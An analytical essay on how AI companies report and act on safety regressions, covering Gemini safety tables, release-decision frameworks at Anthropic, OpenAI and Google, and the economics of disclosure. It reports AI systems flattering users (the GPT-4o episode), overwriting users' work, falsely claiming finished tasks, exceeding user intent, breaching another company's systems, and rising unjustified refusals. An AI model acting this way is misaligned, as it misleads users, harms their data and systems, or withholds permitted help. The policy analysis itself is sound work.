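Under "Known Safety Limitations", Google writes that the model's main limitations relate to tone, because it can come across as "preachy", even though tone had improved by 12.7 points and violations had risen on every safety test in the table. A customer who read only the list of limitations would not learn that the model broke the content rules more often than its predecessor.

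### The same table in later model cards

Google kept publishing the table. It appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), and in Google's cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash. The series runs to September 2026. The figures below are changes in percentage points, and lower is better in every column.

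| Model and date | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image-to-text | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
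| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

None of these cards gives a starting rate or the number of prompts. Google never published Gemini 2.5 Pro's violation rate on the text test it used in November 2025, but the rate must have been at least 10.4%, because the next model's rate was 10.4 percentage points lower and a rate cannot be below zero.

Google replaced the instruction-following column with one for unjustified refusals, which is more useful for judging whether a model has become too cautious. Gemini 3 Pro's results moved in the opposite direction from Gemini 2.5 Flash's, with far fewer text violations and somewhat more unjustified refusals. The new column was hard to interpret at first because Google described it as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts", which makes a higher score sound better. In July 2026, Google added a note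 to each safety and refusal figure that lower is better.

Google's summaries don't always match the figures. It wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro on safety, although two of the three safety results were slightly worse. The differences are tiny. On a test of 1,000 prompts, the text result of +0.10 would be a difference of one answer. "No meaningful change" would have been accurate, and elsewhere in the same paragraph Google calls the results consistent with the earlier model's. The summaries for 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash claim only similar performance.

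Google's explanations of regressions have become less informative since 2025. From Gemini 3 Pro onwards, Google repeats that manual review found the regressions to be overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, but it no longer describes the kinds of request involved. It used the same sentence for 3.8 Flash, whose multilingual regression was larger than the text regression that made news in May 2025. The model cards from this period also report no held-out assurance evaluations. Google instead describes attacks by human specialists from outside the model team, and says that each model met its launch thresholds for child safety.

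Because each Flash model serves as the baseline for the next, a reader can add up the changes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a fall of 3.1 points in text violations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the changes add up to a fall of about 7.6 points, which would undo most of the 8.7-point rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over the last four releases, unjustified refusals rose by about 3 points in total, although Google described them as low each time. Both sums are rough, because Google revises its tests and warns against comparing results across cards. If Google published the two violation rates behind each change, readers could see when a revision had moved the baseline, though comparisons across cards would still be rough.

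Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, has both a model card and a much longer document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions. Much of it concerns whether Argon has reached the capability levels in Google's safety framework, which is a different question from whether Argon breaks the content rules more often than the previous model.

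## Deciding whether to release the model

Companies use test results to decide whether a new model is capable enough to need special safeguards against catastrophe, and whether it behaves well enough for ordinary users. The large developers have published safety frameworks for the first decision, but companies disclose much less about how they make the second.

### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, make the final decision. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, internal experts assess the company's models and draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers receive the draft, this criticism and any outside comments. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an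 outside body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so many releases fall between them. If a model released between reports is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, so people who disagree with a decision have some way to object.

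Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for the work behind these recommendations, along with OpenAI's response that the team still exists.

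Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves it to an unnamed "appropriate governance function" to judge whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence includes how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. If the model has reached one of Google's critical capability levels, the reviewers also get a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The framework doesn't say whether the people who accept that argument are also responsible for meeting the launch date.

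At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who make the final decision on whether to release a model are also responsible for the company's commercial success. This may be hard to avoid, since someone has to weigh safety against usefulness, but it makes a written record important. If executives overrule their safety advisers, the board should be able to see the advice.

### Capability thresholds and ordinary safety results

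OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in biology and chemistry, for example, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI needs safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

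Crossing the High threshold therefore doesn't prevent a release. In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity and released them with additional safeguards. Judging whether the safeguards are good enough is the hard part, and the frameworks give no formula for it. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis and that it balances safety with innovation.

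A model that stays below every threshold passes almost automatically. Google considers such a model's risk acceptable under its framework without further argument. A model can pass this way even if it does worse on the content rules than its predecessor, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

Companies seem to publish pass marks for ordinary content safety rarely, if ever. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) refers to a "safety bar" but gives no figure for it alongside the content-policy results. OpenAI repeated its test on ordinary traffic with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It forecast that the share of replies with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, while the share with unsafe content about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI called the 40% relative rise in sexual content notable, but judged that the absolute rate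 was low and the model still met the bar.

That decision seems reasonable. The rise amounts to about 200 more violations per million replies, before any filters, and OpenAI used a statistical test that makes false alarms fairly likely. But readers can't tell whether 0.07% was close to the limit, or whether OpenAI set a limit before it saw the result.

Companies have a fair reason not to publish a maximum violation rate. The rate depends on how difficult the prompts are, so a company that makes its test harder would have to change the maximum too. A company could avoid most of this problem by instead setting a limit on how much worse the new model may do than the old one on the same prompts.

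Suppose a company decides before testing that it will accept a rise in the violation rate of at most two percentage points, and that it will release the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below two. A rise of 4.1 points with an interval from 2.4 to 5.8, as in the earlier example with 1,000 shared prompts, fails. A test with 200 separate prompts per model also fails, even if both models have a violation rate of 5%, because the interval extends to 4.3 points. At those rates, the company would need a little over 900 prompts per model to pass. This rule therefore gives the company a reason to run large tests. If it instead blocked a release only when the regression was statistically significant, a small test would be easier to pass because it would miss most regressions.

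The company would also need stricter limits for the worst kinds of content. Two extra violations per hundred might be tolerable for insults in fiction, but not for sexual material involving children.

### What a company can do about a bad result

Retraining changes the model itself, so the improvement reaches every customer, including businesses that use the model without the company's own filters. OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions to stop them overwriting users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the instructions, and Sol matched GPT-5.5 at completing difficult tasks without destroying data. However, retraining takes time, and fixing one behaviour can disturb another, so the company has to repeat all its safety tests afterwards, including the ones the model had passed.

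Filters outside the model are quicker to add, and the company can adjust them after release. They work best against a well-defined danger, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. Filters also get in the way of legitimate work, so OpenAI lets people retry a prompt on a less capable model. Filters work poorly against a model's flattery or its false claims to have finished a task, because these can occur in a conversation about anything.

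When a capability is valuable to some people but dangerous in the hands of others, the company can restrict who gets it. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models, and OpenAI reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive biology and cybersecurity capabilities for trusted defenders. But vetting is slow and can exclude competent researchers who lack the right credentials. OpenAI also sees a safety benefit in fairly broad access. In its tests, GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders have a chance to repair their systems before more dangerous models arrive.

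A company can also release the model in stages, starting with a small group of users. This limits how many people are affected by problems the tests missed. A staged release is useful only if the company measures the right things during the early stage and is prepared to stop.

Releasing the model and disclosing the regression makes sense when the harm is mild and the model benefits users in other ways. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 does, although still rarely. A business that lets the model act on its systems can then require a person to confirm risky steps. Disclosure helps members of the public much less if they never read the system card.

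Sometimes a company can't make a model safe enough in time and has to hold it back. Users then lose the model's benefits, and a competitor may release something similar anyway. The company can still publish a safety report without a public launch. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview while withholding the model from general release, which let outsiders learn about the model before most of them could use it.

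A model that a company withholds from release can still be dangerous inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026. A decision to withhold a model should therefore also cover which employees may use it and what it may connect to.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and soon had to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision.

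The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering people. It was also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

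The trial with users was badly suited to catching flattery. It relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The flattery that made the model unsafe could therefore improve its results in the trial. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

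Willison (2025) considered OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers. OpenAI also says this was the wrong decision. But the warning was hard to act on, because nobody had explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A company also couldn't release many updates if it cancelled every one that seemed a little odd.

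OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days and asked the testers for examples. It could then have written conversations in which a user says something false or proposes a reckless plan, and run them on both versions. This would have taken little effort and given OpenAI a measurement instead of a vague impression.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an impression and user trials look good. It also promised to add flattery tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. The first promise matters most because a model could previously fail in these areas without formally failing its safety review. OpenAI didn't explain how strong an impression would have to be to stop a launch.

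### Delays and withdrawals in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that the company had delayed the release and voluntarily informed the US government (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

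At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework called for the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a more limited response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Much of the other work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI moved it to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued under the new controls.

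A strict reader of the framework could say that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra. OpenAI could reply that it had only preliminary evidence at the time, and that the work it allowed to continue met its new security requirements. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The episode does show that a safety framework can lead a company to pause training and spend computing power on monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. But the pause was also a response to the risks that the Hugging Face breach had exposed, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would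 have done about Astra's test results alone.

Governments also influence these decisions. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the US government's request. Its system card followed on 9 July and described safeguards for delivering the models worldwide at scale. Also in June, a US directive led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic released their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September.

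The request and the directive affected customers differently. A limited preview makes people wait for a model they do not yet have, while a shutdown takes away one they may have built a product on. A company planning a release should therefore know which earlier model it would move customers to if the new one is shut down, and keep that earlier model running.

### When competitors do not wait

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could apply even to a model with Critical risk, whereas OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the situation has changed, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It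 must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's unprotected model already gives good instructions for a cyberattack, blocking those instructions in ChatGPT mainly inconveniences legitimate users. But every company can reason this way. One company could release a model with weak safeguards, a second could lower its own to slightly above that level, and a third could then treat the second as the standard. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because the least careful company still sets the reference point.

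Google considers competitors as part of its normal assessment. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Its framework describes no separate approval or announcement when this argument is important to a decision. Anthropic's rules are stricter. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors and believes the overall risk from the industry is high, its risk report must explain how the comparison affected the decision. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the decision.

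Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it stopped promising to pause regardless of what others do. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In the original 2023 policy, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

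Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an interview in which an Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

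In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding.

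That reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke its own rules, but not a more practical objection. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company that made it. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it would stop while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the commitment until then and used the exception it had already written. Anthropic says the situation looked likely enough to prepare for. This is a reason to explain in advance when the exception would apply, but a weaker reason to drop the commitment in every other case.

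Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes two promises to delay, both covering models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often not know whether either condition applies. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, neither promise would require it to wait.

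Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it is still free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the July version adds that it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. But every company has this freedom. OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work on its own, but it was too short to show whether OpenAI would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework that called for the pause.

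## Whether to publish results that show a decline

A company that releases a model despite a worse safety result has to decide whether to publish that result. The law determines this in some cases, but it mostly covers catastrophic risks, so companies are largely free to choose whether to report an ordinary rise in content-policy violations.

Hardly anyone argues in public for hiding bad results, and companies that publish late or not at all usually defend a narrower position. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, it told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Google's plan to publish a fuller report "once per model family". They add that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".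 Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), who support disclosure, explain more systematically what developers risk by disclosing in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They discuss models that companies use for their own research, but many of the same risks apply to a published regression.

### What publishing a decline achieves

Customers can adapt to a decline if they know about it. Suppose a business runs a homework helper on a model, and the developer reports that the next version breaks the content rules more often when users send pictures. The business can stay on the old version, turn off picture uploads or test its own product before switching. If the developer doesn't report the decline, the business will probably upgrade, because new models are usually better.

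Publishing the results also lets outsiders judge whether the company should have released the model. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, complained that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro contained too little information to verify the company's safety commitments, according to Dataconomy. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, made a similar complaint and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Shapiro, citing TechCrunch, reports a more specific complaint about Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*. Thomas Woodside said the lack of detail about the violations made it "hard for independent analysts to know whether there's a problem". A company can therefore admit a decline and still give outsiders too little detail to assess it.

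Finally, a company that has to explain a decline in public has more reason to fix it. Charnock and colleagues expect disclosure to improve safety practices, partly because developers want to look better than their competitors. They also cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. The evidence from AI is thin. In the releases after Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's text violations fell by nearly as much as they had risen, but Google might have fixed the problem without publicity.

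### The objections

A candid company can end up with a worse reputation than a secretive one. Google's disclosure about Gemini 2.5 Flash led to critical news stories and an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. A competitor whose model had declined just as much could have avoided both by publishing nothing. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting public disclosures to high-level summaries, but concede that this cannot remove the risk to a developer's reputation. It would help more if every large developer reported the same kind of result, because readers could then see whether a rise of four points was unusual, and no company would stand out merely for admitting one. The risk to reputation is therefore a better argument for requiring every company to publish than for letting each one choose. Google kept the same table in its later model cards despite the bad publicity, although it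 explained the regressions less fully.

Publication could also make the tests worse. Staff who know that every bad result will become public may choose easier prompts or avoid tests they expect the model to fail. This worry is more serious than the one about headlines, because the company would know less about its own model while its reports looked better. The company could reduce the temptation by committing to publish a fixed set of tests and leaving staff free to experiment outside that set. If an experiment finds a serious problem, the company should disclose it and add the test to the set for the next release.

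Raw figures can mislead people. A rise in violations may consist mostly of false alarms or crude jokes, but a reader who sees only the total may imagine instructions for making bombs. Companies should address this by publishing more, including a severity scale, which Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Flash lacked. A company should define the severity levels before it sees the model's answers, or it will be tempted to set the threshold for "serious" just above the worst answer it found.

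Some details can help attackers. If a company reports that its safeguards fail more often in Swahili, for example, people who want forbidden answers will try Swahili. But they could easily discover this themselves by trying a few languages, whereas a customer with Swahili-speaking users may not know about the problem. The case for secrecy is much stronger for the prompts themselves, particularly those that got a model to help with a weapon. A company can withhold these and still publish the category, the number of prompts and both models' violation rates. It can also delay publishing a sensitive detail until it has fixed the weakness. For information that is too dangerous or commercially valuable to publish, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a redacted summary and sharing the rest with regulators or trusted third parties. They note that AI companies have already given government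 testers non-public versions of their safety classifiers, and that the companies strengthened their safeguards using the workarounds the testers found.

A company's lawyers may worry that publishing a decline amounts to an admission. If the model later harms someone, the victim can use the report to show that the company knew about the risk. But staying silent is also risky, because a court may order the company to hand over its internal results, and the company would then have to explain why it knew about the decline and warned nobody. A clear warning might help its defence, though this will depend on the country and the harm.

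Lawmakers could make companies pay damages for staying silent, but this can backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a result by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation worry less about what a seller might be hiding, so they pay more for a product whose seller says nothing. In a later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, sellers who hide bad news also lose reputation, so those with the worst news disclose it, while those with moderately bad news still keep quiet. These models fit AI only partly because they describe people buying an asset, and a person harmed by an AI model may never have bought anything or seen a safety report.

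### How to read a company's silence

Economists have studied since the early 1980s whether sellers will voluntarily reveal bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a merchant selling closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The merchant knows how many apples are in each box and may leave the label blank, but may not lie. A sensible buyer will assume that a box with a blank label is empty, because a merchant with three apples would have written "at least three". The buyer will also take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have said so. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller says, so the seller might as well tell the whole truth. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not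 falsify it, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

Suppose many companies have each tested a model, the models' violation rates are spread evenly from 0% to 10%, and customers know that all the companies have tested. If nobody publishes, customers will assume that each model has the average rate, 5%. Every company with a rate below 5% can improve its reputation by publishing, so it does. The silent companies now have rates between 5% and 10%, and customers revise their guess to 7.5%. Companies between 5% and 7.5% then gain by publishing, which raises the guess to 8.75%, then to about 9.4%, and so on. In the end, only a company with the worst possible rate, 10%, has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

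If unravelling worked this well in AI, nobody would need to require publication, but it depends on several conditions. Customers have to notice when a company withholds results and hold that against it, and many don't read safety reports. Companies must also tell the truth, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the result relies on anti-fraud laws strong enough to ensure this. Grossman also assumed that buyers could check the seller's statement after the sale, as they can by counting apples. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because "best" is too vague. A violation rate on private prompts is more precise, but customers can't check it either.

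Publishing must also do companies little harm. Suppose that bad headlines damage a company that publishes as much as an extra percentage point of violations would, whatever its result. A company with a rate of 9% that publishes then fares as badly as if customers believed its rate was 10%. In the example, unravelling stops at 8%, and the worst fifth of companies stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that harm from publishing prevents full disclosure only if it is large enough that some companies would do worse by publishing than by letting everyone think they had the worst possible result. Bad headlines probably meet this condition, because they do the most damage to companies with the worst results, which also have the least to gain by publishing.

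*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when competitors couldn't use it. Later researchers took up the theory that managers can do so because outsiders may not know whether they have any information to disclose. When a company reports no result, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is hiding a bad one or never ran the test.

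Suppose now that only half of the companies have tested, and that customers can't tell which. Among 100 companies, 50 have not tested, and their models have an average rate of 5%. Customers therefore have a fairly innocent explanation for silence, and a company with a bad result can hide behind it. Unravelling stops at the rate where publishing and staying silent are equally good, which is where a company's own rate equals the average for all the silent companies. If q is the share of companies that have tested, this cut-off is:

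cut-off = 10% × [1 − √(1 − q)] / q

When q is one half, the cut-off is about 5.9%. Companies that have tested and have a rate below this publish their results. The other 21 or so that have tested, with an average rate of 7.9%, stay silent, as do the 50 that have not tested. The average rate across all the silent companies is 5.9%. A company with a rate of 7% would hurt itself by publishing, because customers expect a silent company to have a rate of about 5.9%.

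| Companies that have tested | Tested companies publish below | Share of tested companies that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9% | 41% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 9% |

Even slight doubt about whether a company has tested is enough for some companies to hide their results. If 99 companies in 100 have tested, about one in eleven of those still hides its result.

The large AI developers resemble Grossman's merchant more closely for some tests than for others. Everyone knows that they test for violations of their content rules, so customers should be suspicious when those results are missing. It is much harder to know whether a company has run a less common test. For example, an outsider might have suspected OpenAI of hiding a bad result on flattery for GPT-4o, when its release process had no test for flattery. Bankston couldn't tell what Google's silence about Gemini 2.5 Pro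 meant. According to Kahn and Nolan, he thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full launch.

A company can also publish some results and withhold others. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of an investment fund that presents a short trading record because a longer one would include more poor returns. Investors don't know when the fund began trading, so they can't tell that anything is missing. Similarly, a company that runs 30 safety tests can publish the best ten and let readers assume it ran only ten.

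Milgrom shows how much it would help readers to know the total number of results. He considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Someone reading ten results out of 30 could assume the same about the missing 20 only if the company had said that there were 30. Milgrom also notes that his main result assumes, in effect, that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

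A duty to say which tests a company has run therefore matters as much as a duty to publish the results. With a list of tests, customers can distinguish a company that is hiding a result from one that has not tested, and they can ask the second why it didn't. If companies had to publish results but could choose whether to test, one reason for testing would be weaker. In the example, customers would know that a company that published nothing had not tested, and they would assume a rate of 5%. A company that did test would also have a rate of 5% on average, so it could expect no gain in reputation to offset the cost of testing. It would still want to find faults before its users did, but it could no longer advertise a good result and hide a bad one.

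### Selective publication of antidepressant trials

Medicine is one of the few fields where we can compare what companies found with what the public could read. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify in advance how it will analyse them, and then report the results. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial.

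| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The journals contained 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The drugs did work, since each one beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials.

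In addition to the missing trials, 11 articles highlighted a positive result as if it were the main one, although the main result the company had specified in advance was not statistically significant. Nine of the 11 left that result out. An AI company could do the same with a safety report by leading with the categories that improved.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Turner and colleagues could measure the bias because a regulator held the complete file. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable file of its safety tests, so the antidepressant figures cannot show how much AI companies leave out. The study also examined selective reporting of whether the drugs worked, not of their side effects, which would be a closer parallel to safety testing. Journals may have caused some of the bias by rejecting dull results, whereas AI companies publish their own reports.

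Selecting which results to publish could be easier in AI than in medicine, because a drug trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients, while a company can run dozens of safety tests in a day. Suppose that two models each break the policy on 5% of prompts, and that a company compares them on 20 tests, each with 1,000 separate prompts per model. If the company publishes only the ten tests on which the new model did best, it will report an average improvement of about three-quarters of a percentage point, even though both models break the policy equally often.

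Reporting in medicine has since improved. Medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law made both registration and reporting of results compulsory for many trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals, and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%) appeared in a form that agreed with the FDA's conclusions. For the older drugs, the share of negative trials reported accurately was 11%, by a slightly different count from the first study's. The new rules probably helped, but the earlier scandal over antidepressants may have changed companies' behaviour anyway.

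Six of the other eight negative trials were never published. The company behind the remaining two combined them in one article and departed from the original plan for handling patients who had dropped out, which produced a significant result. The article reported the separate, non-significant results only from the fifth page of its results section. An overall safety score can likewise hide a regression by averaging it with improvements elsewhere.

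### Naming the tests in advance

AI companies could adapt the rules that helped in medicine, so that publishing safety results would not depend on a company's willingness to embarrass itself. A company would name its tests before running them, keep a core set the same from one model to the next, and report every result in that set.

Along with the test's title, the company should record the number of prompts, the grader, the settings, the baseline model and how large a rise it will count as a regression. Otherwise it could run the promised test in several ways and publish the most flattering version. It can keep the prompts private and publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is calculated from the file of prompts and changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later sees the prompts can recalculate the code and confirm that the company did not change the prompts after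 seeing the results.

A fixed core set of tests makes it obvious when one disappears. Google's recurring safety table comes close to this, although Google revises the tests behind it. The main difficulty is that AI tests become less useful over time, so a company will sometimes have to replace the prompts and run both the old and new models on the new ones. It will also need to add tests as new problems appear, as OpenAI promised to do for flattery. But it should not be able to drop a test without notice in the release where the result turned bad.

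Reporting every result means including those that are dull, inconvenient or hard to interpret. If a test was faulty, the company can say so and explain why, as OpenAI did with two groups of monitoring tasks. The company can run as many extra tests as it likes, but should label them as additional so that readers know it chose to publish them after seeing the results.

Some scientific journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess a study's question and methods before anyone collects data, and the journal provisionally decides whether to publish on that basis. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, though the major medical journals had been slow to adopt it, according to Turner and colleagues. An outside body could review an AI company's test plan in the same way and object to a weak test before the company had a result to defend.

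These rules need someone to enforce them. Turner and colleagues report that the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected under the 2007 law, and that many journals still published trials whose sponsors had registered them late or not at all. Enforcement could be easier in one respect for AI safety reports. If the list of planned tests is public, anyone can compare it with the finished report and see what is missing, without access to the model.

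## Writing up a result that got worse

A company that publishes a decline still has to choose which earlier model to compare against, which unit to use and how to word the result. These choices can change a reader's impression as much as the result does. Anthropic could truthfully have written, using figures from one test in its September 2026 system card, that Claude Fable 5.1 gives harmful answers 83% more often than an earlier Claude model, about equally often, or two-thirds less often.

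### How developers described declines in 2026

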